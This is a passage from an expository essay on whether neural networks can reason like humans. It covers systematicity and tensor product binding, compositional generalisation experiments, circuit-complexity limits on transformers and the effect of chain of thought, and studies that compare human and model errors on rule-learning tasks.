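Other critics attacked the fourth step. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had already tried many times to build networks with structured representations. The best-known proposal came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding together the vectors for its words. Addition ignores order, so "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" get the same vector. The network needs some way to record who is doing what. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. The network could have one vector for Ann-as-lover and an unrelated one for Ann-as-beloved. That would distinguish the sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing would then explain why a mind with one of these vectors also has the other.

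*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) explains Smolensky's method in terms of fillers, which are the elements of a structure, and roles, which are their positions. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. For a filler (a, b) and a role (c, d), this gives a grid with ac and ad in the top row and bc and bd in the bottom row. Adding up the grids for all the filler-role pairs in a sentence gives the sentence's representation.

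Let Ann be (1, 2) and Bob (3, 1), and let the lover role be (1, 1) and the beloved role (1, −1). The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. A slash separates the two rows of each grid.

| | Ann loves Bob | Bob loves Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Lover's name bound to its role | 1, 1 / 2, 2 | 3, 3 / 1, 1 |
| Beloved's name bound to its role | 3, −3 / 1, −1 | 1, −1 / 2, −2 |
| Sum of the two grids | 4, −2 / 3, 1 | 4, 2 / 3, −1 |

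The sums differ, so the network can tell the sentences apart. The first column, 4 and 3, is the same in both sums because it is Ann plus Bob. The second column records who loves whom.

A step called unbinding recovers the names. To find the lover in "Ann loves Bob", we multiply each row by the lover role entry by entry, add the products and divide by two. The top row gives (4 × 1 + −2 × 1)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2 = 2, so the lover is (1, 2), which is Ann. With the beloved role, the rows give (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is Bob. The same two calculations on the other grid give Bob as the lover and Ann as the beloved. Adding Cleo requires only one new vector, which can be used in either role.

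### Is this mere implementation?

*Systematicity redux* sums up the dilemma Smolensky faced. Connectionism fails as a theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, but if it does so by implementing a language of thought, it offers no alternative to one. Tensor products seem to lead to the second outcome, since roles and fillers closely resemble positions and symbols.

One reply is that they are not symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. Their theory requires the parts of a thought to be physical parts of a brain state and to cause what happens next. None of the four numbers for "Ann loves Bob" represents Ann alone. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made this objection to Smolensky in 1990, arguing that a part cannot cause anything if it can be recovered from a representation but isn't actually in it. However, a later layer of a network can do the unbinding with a fixed multiplication, and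 its output will then depend on who loves whom, which seems to be enough for the parts to count as causes.

A better reason to object to the word "mere" is that the two descriptions can lead to different predictions. Unbinding is exact only when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A network with two numbers per role can keep two roles fully separate, but not three. If it had to record who introduced whom to whom, the name it recovered for one role would contain traces of the other two names. It might then mix up the people in ways that a purely symbolic description would not predict. McCoy and colleagues note, however, that unbinding can still be very accurate in practice.

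The outcome of this dispute matters little to the claim that neural networks cannot reason as humans do. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to networks that implement a symbol system. By Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence, a network that implemented the symbol system people use would reason as people do. Their argument would rule out human-like reasoning in networks only if networks could not acquire the necessary structure.

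### New combinations of old words

Researchers have mostly tested for this structure by looking at behaviour, which is not quite what Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking about. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: "Ann loves Ann", "Ann loves Bob", "Bob loves Ann" and "Bob loves Bob". A mind could store them as a list and use them perfectly. But if every speaker had all four, the list wouldn't explain why nobody had only three. Failure on new combinations therefore shows that a network lacks the general ability, at least on that test, but success doesn't show whether it has symbols with structure.

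Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran an influential test of this kind in 2018. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The networks learned to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and testing in several ways:

| What was new in the test | Correct answers |
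|---|---|
| A random selection of commands | more than 99% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | about 21% at best |
| Combinations with "jump", a word the networks had practised only by itself | about 1% at best |

The last result is the most revealing because the networks had learned what "jump" meant and had seen "twice" with other verbs, but could not combine the two. A person with the same gap would know who Cleo is and understand "Ann loves Bob" but not "Cleo loves Bob".

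In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported success with a standard transformer after changing its training. Each training example was a small invented language in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "dax" meant a red disc and "blicket" meant "three times", then "dax blicket" meant three red discs. The network saw several phrases with their meanings and had to interpret a new one. Memorising the words did not help, because their meanings changed from one example to the next. In the main test, one colour word appeared only by itself among the examples, as "jump" had in 2018, and the network had to combine it with the operations.

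People with no special training got about four in five answers right, as did a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained to make human-like errors. They described another version, which learned only from correct answers, as perfectly systematic. GPT-4, a language model released that year, got 58 per cent.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the supposedly perfect version on 100 new phrases from the same test languages, trying each with every pairing of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. One difficult phrase had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue was the colour the examples showed only by itself. "Surround" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "after" swaps the parts before and after it, so the answer is three blue discs followed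 by red, blue, red. The network was right in 46 per cent of the pairings, or 64 per cent when the examples came in shuffled order. Yet it could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which has the same structure.

Other results depended on details that should make no difference. With the examples in a fixed order, accuracy on the difficult phrase was 62 per cent when green was the colour shown only by itself, and 16 per cent when yellow was. The network's training included rules with outputs two to eight discs long. It could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, with declining accuracy, but could not learn to repeat it one time or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though its training included lengths three and five.

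These failures are good evidence that this network did not learn the general operations, but weaker evidence that people would do better, because nobody has given people the same new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and it would be odd for an adult to be able to repeat a disc three or five times but not four. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil (2026), in *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that difficulty also depends on the type of new combination and the number of modifiers the network has to combine.

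Small networks have the advantage that researchers know what they were trained on. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) argues that we can't judge whether a model can recombine parts without knowing what the parts are and where they appeared in training. Large language models have been trained on many sentences with the same names on both sides of "loves", so their understanding of "Bob loves Ann" is little evidence of whether they could understand it with less training.

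### How systematic are people?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires only that systematicity is typical of human language. If abilities usually come in related groups, that pattern needs an explanation, even if there are exceptions. Idioms are one exception, since someone can know the words "kick" and "bucket" without knowing what it means to kick the bucket. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not claim that language is perfectly regular, and they admit that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are.

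They also make a bolder claim about inference, that people who can draw one conclusion can generally draw others of the same logical form. This claim is easier to doubt. In Studdiford and Lupyan's *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people answered simple questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. Their average accuracy was 71 per cent, and irrelevant details affected how well they did. One set of questions asked whether something north of Ali is still north of him after he turns around. The answer is always yes, but people were right 64 per cent of the time about distant things such as cities and 58 per cent about nearby things such as paintings. People who saw a question twice tended to make the same mistake again, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

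The participants in that experiment understood both "the painting is north of Ali" and "Chicago is north of Ali", but they reasoned better about one than the other. So the results count against the stronger premise about inference, which matters most for a theory of reasoning, but not against the premise about Ann and Bob.

Defenders of symbols can reply that people have a systematic competence which their performance sometimes hides. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that people understand more sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that limited memory was the obstacle. Millière and Buckner say that any appeal to such limits needs independent evidence, and that the same explanation should be allowed for language models' failures. Limited memory might explain why Lake and Baroni's network could not repeat a disc nine times, but it would not explain why the network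 also failed to repeat one once.

Behaviour that looks regular need not come from abstract rules. Studdiford and Lupyan cite Enyan and McCoy (2026) for the possibility that mechanisms sensitive to particular content could produce it. The list of four sentences is a very simple example, because each entry concerns particular people but together the entries let Ann and Bob swap places.

### What architecture leaves to training

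Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's architecture permits unsystematic minds. The network that could not repeat a disc four times was a transformer. But the language models that handle "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" without difficulty are also transformers, so the architecture doesn't prevent systematic behaviour. How well a network deals with new combinations depends heavily on its training.

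Futrell and Mahowald give an example from grammar. To turn "The girl who can sing will marry Bob" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front, although "can" comes first. In 2018, researchers found that recurrent networks learned to move the first auxiliary verb, which works for simple sentences but here produces "Can the girl who sing will marry Bob?" In 2025, other researchers used the same training data with a different training objective, and their networks learned the rule that depends on sentence structure.

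Training may produce the kind of structure that Smolensky wanted to design. McCoy and colleagues trained networks on tasks such as reversing a list of letters, which requires keeping track of both the letters and their positions. They then replaced a network's internal representation of the list with one they had calculated from fillers and roles, and the network's answers hardly changed. This worked for transformers, recurrent networks and simpler networks with neither attention nor recurrence. They report similar structure in seven large language models.

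Training may favour shared parts because they require far fewer representations. With 1,000 names, there are a million sentences of the form "Ann loves Bob". A network that stored each sentence separately would need a million representations, whereas one that used fillers and roles would need 1,000 vectors for the names and two for the roles. This pressure towards shared parts may be the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn said connectionists lacked. However, it doesn't guarantee that a network will develop them, since one trained on only a few combinations could store those as a list.

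People and networks might still differ even if they agree on every sentence about Ann and Bob. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, people are systematic because of how their minds are built, and even a child with very limited experience of language could reverse the sentence. A network would be systematic only if its training had made it so. Lake and Baroni have suggested that children, too, may learn to be systematic by practising many tasks that require it. If so, people and networks would differ only in degree.

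## Mathematical limits on what a transformer can compute

Training may give a transformer the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but it doesn't add layers. In each forward pass, the network runs through its layers once, however many premises the problem has. Computer scientists have used this fact to prove limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass, and these proofs are the most rigorous support for the impossibility claim. Other proofs show that a network can exceed these limits by writing out intermediate steps or repeating its layers.

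### Layers and serial steps

A transformer layer processes every position in the text at the same time, but no position can use what another has just computed until the next layer. A network with 32 layers can therefore do thousands of operations in parallel, but only a few dozen one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this parallelism makes it practical to train very large networks. They speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

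A long problem may still need few serial steps. Suppose a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over several hundred times. To find out which side is up, we only have to count the turns and check whether the total is odd. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a one-layer transformer can do this in practice.

Swaps are harder because their order matters. Five books, A to E, stand on a shelf, and someone exchanges two of them at a time:

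| Swap | Places exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | B C D A E |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | E A D C B |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | A E D C B |
| 7 | 3 and 5 | A E B C D |
| 8 | 4 and 5 | A E B D C |

In a single pass, the network is given only the list of swaps and must output the final order straight away. If it updated the order one swap at a time, it would need roughly one layer per swap. It is quicker to combine neighbouring swaps. Swaps 1 and 2 together move the first book to third place and the next two books one place forward, whichever books they are. Combining one pair doesn't require the result of any other, so the network can combine all the pairs at once, then combine the results in the same way. Each entry below shows what the combined swaps would do to a shelf that started as A B C D E.

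| Round | Swaps combined | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | BCADE, EBDCA, DACBE, ABECD |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | ECDAB, DAECB |
| 3 | 1–8 | AEBDC |

A list of n swaps takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows much more slowly than the number of swaps, but a network with a fixed number of layers will still run out of layers if the list is long enough.

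A network that writes down each intermediate order avoids this problem. Each pass only has to find the latest order and apply the next swap to it, which takes the same few layers however long the list is.

### The class TC0

Complexity theorists use circuits to study questions such as whether a cleverer method could solve the book problem in one pass for lists of every length. A circuit is an arrangement of simple gates with no loops. Each gate takes in bits and produces one bit. An AND gate produces 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another.

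TC0 is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with the same depth for inputs of every length. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n. Similarly, an office might hire more clerks for a longer file but still have to finish in the same number of rounds of passing notes. The coin problem is in TC0 because the circuits can use MAJORITY gates to count.

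Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. Their main assumption is that each number inside the network has at most about log n bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), explains that such proofs replace each calculation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. MAJORITY gates handle the averaging that attention requires. A fixed number of layers then becomes a fixed-depth circuit. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to numbers with far more bits than practical computers use.

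The book problem belongs to a class called NC1, whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to log n. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that with five or more objects, the problem is as hard as any in that class. If a fixed-depth TC0 circuit could solve it, every problem in NC1 would be in TC0. Most theorists doubt this, but nobody has disproved it. With four or fewer objects, known shortcuts let TC0 circuits solve the problem.

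*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows how to encode rearrangements of five objects as chess moves, so working out the final board from a list of moves is at least as hard as the book problem. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) also treats tracking changes to a program's variables as a problem of this type.

### How much written steps add

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* excludes networks that read their own output. Its limit therefore doesn't apply to a model that writes a chain of thought before it answers. Other proofs have established how much such a model gains:

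| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer with fixed layers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, including the book problem |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

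A chain of only about log n tokens adds little because there are few enough possible chains that a fixed-depth circuit with enough gates can check them all at once.

The last two rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), which proves that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a record of each move. To find the symbol at the machine's current location, it adds up the recorded moves to work out where the machine is, finds the record of the machine's last visit there, and reads what the machine wrote. The proof uses an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, and a slightly modified way of rescaling the vectors.

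Li and colleagues proved a similar result by showing that a transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. Each number needs only a fixed number of bits, though the vectors must grow in proportion to log n. They also trained transformers on rearrangements of five objects and two other tasks that probably require many serial steps. The networks succeeded with written steps once they had more than a few layers, but without written steps they needed many layers or failed.

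Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey includes a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of their output. Some problems may still be impractical to solve this way, since a method that needs n² written steps for an input of n tokens would need a million steps for a thousand tokens.

### Networks that loop internally

A network can also take more serial steps without writing anything. A looped transformer has some opening layers, a middle block that runs repeatedly with the same weights, and some closing layers. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues experimented with this design as a way to apply more computation to reasoning problems. The model that needed several iterations to settle on "glow sticks" also refines its internal state this way. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) calls this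 latent thought because the intermediate states don't have to be words.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that repeating the block about log n times is enough to solve the book problem. It is also enough to solve graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. Comparing Leo's height with Zoe's is an example. We can draw an arrow from each person to someone they are taller than, and Leo is taller than Zoe if a path of arrows leads from him to her.

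The looped network starts with the direct arrows and joins paths end to end, so the longest path it has checked doubles with every round. It needs two rounds for the three premises between Leo and Zoe, and ten for a chain of a thousand. But for n people, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, one for each combination of starting point, midpoint and end point. For 100 people, that is a million tokens.

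Blank tokens, or padding, provide space for parallel work but no extra serial steps. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and enough padding can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If it also repeats a block of layers about (log n)^d times, where n is the input length, it can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, whose circuits have depth proportional to (log n)^d. These proofs use idealised attention, but in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) obtained equivalent results for ordinary attention and for vectors of different lengths. They found that depth and the number of bits per number were the important factors.

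Some problems take fewer loops than written steps. About log n loops are enough for the book problem, but a transformer that writes the same number of steps is still limited to problems in TC0. A loop updates the vectors at every position in the text, while a written step adds only one token.

### What the proofs leave open

These limits apply to inputs that can grow indefinitely, but any real list of swaps is finite. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a suitable transformer with d layers can solve problems like the book problem for lists of up to 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 items. This gives 54 items for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80. The true limits could be higher, since the formula describes just one way to build the network.

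The theorems also concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may never find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. For each network, they found the longest sequence on which it was still at least 95 per cent accurate. Their results fitted the equation

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

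where d is the number of layers and n is that length. Doubling the length took about five more layers, slightly more than the theory required. By this equation, a network with 24 layers could follow about 310 rearrangements. Adding width helped much less. In networks with six layers, doubling the length of the vectors from 512 to 1,024 numbers extended the sequence from about 23 rearrangements to 30.

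In this case, networks learned roughly what they could express in theory. But they were trained on a single task at a huge scale, and a language model trained on ordinary text might not learn the same method. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is connecting such theorems to the behaviour of trained models.

Most of the impossibility results also depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the argument about five books would fail. Mathematicians have not even ruled out that TC0 equals P.

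Some limits are unconditional. Li and colleagues proved that if each number has a fixed number of bits, as in real computers, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0, the class without MAJORITY gates. The book problem and the coin problem are both definitely outside AC0, yet one-layer networks can solve the coin problem at the lengths researchers have tried. An unconditional limit on long inputs can therefore be a poor guide to what a network does with inputs of ordinary length.

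Chen and colleagues proved another unconditional limit in 2024, for tasks that apply one function after another. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates that this limit would begin to affect a particular 28-layer language model only if the number of tokens in the prompt were more than 10^34 digits long.

### People have limits too

A person who follows the swaps keeps the current order in mind and updates it after each one. Five books have only 120 possible orders, so a longer list of swaps takes more time but no more memory. A transformer's single pass differs because it has the same number of layers however long the list is.

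In practice, people make mistakes. Someone who gets one swap in a hundred wrong has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 swaps without an error. If the whole list appeared for only a second, few people would manage even eight swaps. It would be unfair to compare a network that has to answer at once with a person who has unlimited time and a notepad, because that person is more like a model that writes out its steps.

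The brain's recurrent connections do not remove every limit either. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) compares transformers, transformers with written steps, and recurrent networks on problems made up of nested parts, such as (6 + 2) × (4 − 5). Under standard assumptions, as the problems grow, transformers need more layers or more written steps, while recurrent networks need more memory, especially if the parts arrive in an inconvenient order. A person doing nested sums in her head also has to remember partial results.

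### When written steps help in practice

Kurtulush tested whether writing out reasoning helps more on problems that require more serial computation. Three language models from 2024 answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge, science and programming. They either wrote out their reasoning or answered within a length limit, usually 32 tokens, that left little room for intermediate steps.

Written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on mathematics but by less than five on general knowledge and science. The largest model's results on school mathematics problems depended on the number of steps:

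| Steps in the problem | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more (only 14 problems) | 7% | 93% |

Written steps helped about as much when Kurtulush used versions of the problems with different names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain the benefit.

We would expect the decline from 54 to 7 per cent if the model ran out of serial steps. But written reasoning raised accuracy by 44 points even on one-step problems, and a model with 64 layers should have enough depth for a single sum. Written reasoning must therefore help in some other way too, perhaps because models train on worked solutions. The programming results are also harder to explain, since written reasoning raised the largest model's score by 23 points but lowered the smallest model's by 29.

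The experiment does not test the theorems directly. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, while the school problems take only a handful of steps, and Kurtulush matched tests to complexity classes only roughly. The models may also have seen the general knowledge and science questions in training, in which case writing out steps would help little. As Kurtulush acknowledges, the models that wrote more also did more computation, so the results can't separate the effect of writing more from the effect of the extra computation.

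### The impossibility claim that survives

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers in a single pass cannot track the order of five objects through arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements. The theorems do not show that transformers, or neural networks in general, are incapable of long serial reasoning. The same transformer could solve the book problem by writing down the order after each rearrangement, and a looped transformer could solve it without writing anything.

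Limited depth can also rule out some ways a network might have reached its answer. Suppose a transformer with 24 layers correctly gives the order of five books after 300 swaps, in a single pass. It can't have updated the order one swap at a time, as a person would, because it doesn't have enough layers. It must have used a different algorithm that combines many swaps in parallel. A transformer that writes down the order after each swap could be following the person's procedure, though the written steps alone would not prove it.

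## Experiments that give people and models the same tasks

Few tasks let researchers deduce a model's method as clearly as tracking five books through 300 swaps in a single pass. For most kinds of reasoning, researchers give people and models the same problems and compare their behaviour. How much they learn depends on what they compare besides the scores.

### What mistakes add to scores

If a person and a model each answer 25 questions and each get five wrong, their equal scores are weak evidence of a shared method, because any two solvers of similar skill would score the same. Missing the same five questions would be more striking. There are 53,130 ways to choose five questions from 25, so two solvers whose mistakes fell at random would almost never match. But the person and the model might also miss the same questions because those questions are hard by any method, or because the model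 has learned from human writing which mistakes people make.

Learning curves add information about timing by showing how accuracy changes as a learner sees more examples. Someone learning which shapes belong to a category might start with the rule "blue ones". Her accuracy will drop when she meets blue shapes that don't belong, and recover once she finds a better rule. If a model's accuracy drops at the same shapes, it was probably using a similar rule.

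Even a near-perfect match between a model's answers and people's doesn't show that they use the same algorithm. An experiment in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) illustrates this. It used the number game, in which a hidden program produces certain numbers from 1 to 100. Players see a few of the numbers and judge which others the program might produce. For example, 20 seems likely after 60, 80, 10 and 30, but 53 seems likelier after 60, 52, 57 and 55.

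A Bayesian model of this game includes 5,084 possible rules, such as "even numbers" or "everything from 50 to 60". It calculates how probable each rule is given the examples, then averages the rules' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Lake and colleagues trained a transformer on games generated from the same set of rules. On new examples, its predictions correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997. The transformer gives each answer in a single forward pass, and its training didn't require it to represent all 5,084 rules or average their predictions. It might do something like that internally, but we can't tell from its answers.

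Psychologists often design an experiment around one or two conditions in which rival theories make different predictions. A model can fit human behaviour well on average but fail in exactly those conditions, as Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. They recommend comparing several models, or versions of one model with different parts or training, to find out which features a good fit depends on.

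### Learning a hidden rule

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared language models with people on a task from a 2016 study. Participants in that study saw sets of one to five shapes and had to pick out the ones that were "wudsy", an invented word defined by a hidden rule. They learned the right answers after each set. A simple rule might be "blue", and a harder one "blue or small, but not both". Some rules depended on the other shapes, such as "the only medium-sized object in its set". There were 112 rules, and about 22 people worked through each test list of 25 sets.

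Loo and colleagues described the same shapes in words to ten language models, including GPT-4 and the much smaller Gemma-7B, and included the correct answers for earlier sets in the prompt. They compared the results with a Bayesian model that resembles Fodor's language of thought. This model combines built-in logical operations such as "and", "not" and "every" into possible rules, and gives higher probability to rules that are short and fit the examples. The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the shapes, when learners had seen the most evidence.

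| | Rules about a shape's own features | Rules that also involve other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 97% | 78% |
| Bayesian model | 99% | 88% |

These scores are weak evidence of which rule each learner had inferred. One hidden rule was "the unique object that is a blue circle". When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule, it gave "small blue circle", which fitted 98 per cent of the labels it had seen. The Bayesian model's best rule was "larger than itself", which rejects every shape but fitted 97 per cent of the labels because few shapes matched the hidden rule.

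GPT-4's stated rules agreed with its own choices, matching 96 per cent of the labels it gave when the true rule concerned a shape's own features. But by the end of the list, GPT-4 had found a rule equivalent to the true one in only 44 per cent of these cases, compared with 82 per cent for the Bayesian model. It never found one when the true rule involved other shapes. When the rule was "same color as another object", GPT-4 produced a long combination of sizes, shapes and colours that fitted 39 per cent of the labels. People may also string features together like this. The 2016 researchers asked participants to describe their rules, but the descriptions were too vague to use.

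Loo and colleagues compared learning curves by measuring how closely the proportion of people who called each shape wudsy correlated with the probability a model gave to that answer. They trained Gemma-7B further on people's answers to one list of shapes for each rule, then tested it on a different list. It explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers, a better fit than the Bayesian model's. Its accuracy often fell at the same shapes as people's did, and by a similar amount.

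A second copy of Gemma-7B, trained on the correct answers instead, was right 93 per cent of the time but explained only 57.6 per cent of the variation. Learning to answer correctly was therefore not enough to make a model behave like people. The copy trained on human answers also had some clear failures, such as staying near chance on "same color as another object", a rule that people and the Bayesian model learned well.

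Loo and colleagues conclude that the language model probably doesn't just implement the Bayesian one, because it fits people better and the language models' stated rules look different. They can't tell whether the difference is in the basic logical operations or in how the model searches for rules. An English "or" in a stated rule might mean the "or" of formal logic or something slightly different.

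### Imitation and shared methods

Other researchers at Brown University, where Loo, Pavlick and Feiman did the study, reacted to it differently. In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, the psychologist David Badre welcomed it as a sign that the networks rely on computations similar to people's. Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher who works with Pavlick but was not involved in the study, was more cautious, saying that training on human language leaves models "implicitly incentivized to mimic human cognitive processes".

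The objection is stronger for the 84.8 per cent result, because Gemma-7B had been trained on human answers to the same task. Loo and colleagues reply that the Bayesian model also had settings fitted to human data. That is true, but those settings could only adjust a model whose logical operations its designers had already chosen, while the extra training could change about 2 per cent of Gemma's parameters in any direction that improved the fit.

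Loo and colleagues' better reply was to train another copy of the model without any examples of 20 randomly chosen rules. It fitted people's answers on those rules about as well as the copy that had seen them, so the model had not just memorised how people respond to each rule. But the extra training made almost no difference on two rules that involved new concepts, namely which colour was in the majority or minority. Even when they added training on the minority rule, the model explained only 22 per cent of the variation in answers to the majority rule.

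These results are consistent with a model that has learned some general facts about people, such as which features they try first and how soon they abandon a rule. Such a model could predict people's answers for unfamiliar rules made from familiar parts. The results don't show whether it finds those rules the way people do.

Lake and colleagues used data from the same 2016 study, and their results also bear on whether a better fit means a different kind of computation. They built a hybrid by first training a small transformer to copy a Bayesian model, as in the number game, and then training it on human answers, so it could depart from the Bayesian model wherever people did. As controls, they trained one network using only the first stage and another using only the second. The scores below are the log probabilities each model gave to people's answers on held-out examples, so a score closer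 to zero is better.

| Model | Number game | Hidden rules about shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,333 | −79,023 |
| Network that only copied the Bayesian model | −31,436 | −77,250 |
| Network that trained only on human answers | −31,465 | −106,926 |
| Hybrid, with both stages | −28,158 | −69,424 |

The hybrid also came first in two other tasks, learning categories and following instructions in an invented language. The hybrid and the network that only copied the Bayesian model were equally accurate on the hidden rules, at 69 per cent, but the hybrid better predicted people's answers, including their mistakes. When the rule was "largest blue object in the set", for example, people sometimes chose blue objects that weren't the largest, and so did the hybrid. In the number game, given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model put a probability of 0.53 on multiples of six and only 0.05 on even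 numbers. After training on human answers, the hybrid behaved as if even numbers had a probability of 0.46.

This weakens one of Loo and colleagues' reasons for thinking their model isn't an implementation of the Bayesian one. The hybrid began as a copy of a symbolic model and ended up fitting people better than the original, so a better fit can come from adjusting a symbolic solution without replacing it. Lake and colleagues also adjusted the Bayesian model of the number game directly, with more than 500,000 free parameters. The adjusted model reached −28,737, about 82 per cent of the hybrid's improvement, while still adding up the predictions of explicit rules. Much of the gain in that game therefore came from fitting the model to people, whatever kind of model it was.

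### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

Models that have not been trained on people's answers to a task can respond much less like people. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, a post on a Springer Nature site for researchers, describes tests of about a dozen models, mostly from OpenAI, ranging from early versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4. One test used problems whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is five cents, but many people say ten, which would bring the total to $1.20.

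The oldest models gave no sensible answers. Later ones often gave the tempting wrong answer, as people do, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 outperformed people. Only a few models gave correct and tempting answers at rates close to the human ones. The problems that people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models, which is a reason to doubt that the ten-cent answers came from the same process in both. A person may say ten cents because subtracting a dollar is quick, while a model may say it because the answer appears so often in writing about this famous puzzle. The researchers used new versions of the problems to make recall less likely, although a model could still carry over the pattern of the original.

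The contrast with the hidden-rule study is smaller than it first appears, because in both studies high accuracy came without a close match to people's mistakes. Loo and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-4, without training on human answers, explained only about 42 per cent of the variation in people's responses to their task. The bat-and-ball tests are also a poor guide to current systems, since even ChatGPT's and GPT-4's results had changed when the researchers retested them a few months later.

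### Failures with more than one explanation

A model's failures are as open to interpretation as its successes. A model may have the competence a test is meant to measure but fail because the test also requires something else, which psychologists call an auxiliary demand. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles that shows how hard it can be to tell whether an auxiliary demand caused a failure.

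In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models did at least as well as the average person on analogies such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with the alphabet in a scrambled order. If the new alphabet begins D, K, A, R, F, B, P, M and DKA becomes DKF, then RFB becomes RFM, because M comes two places after B. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

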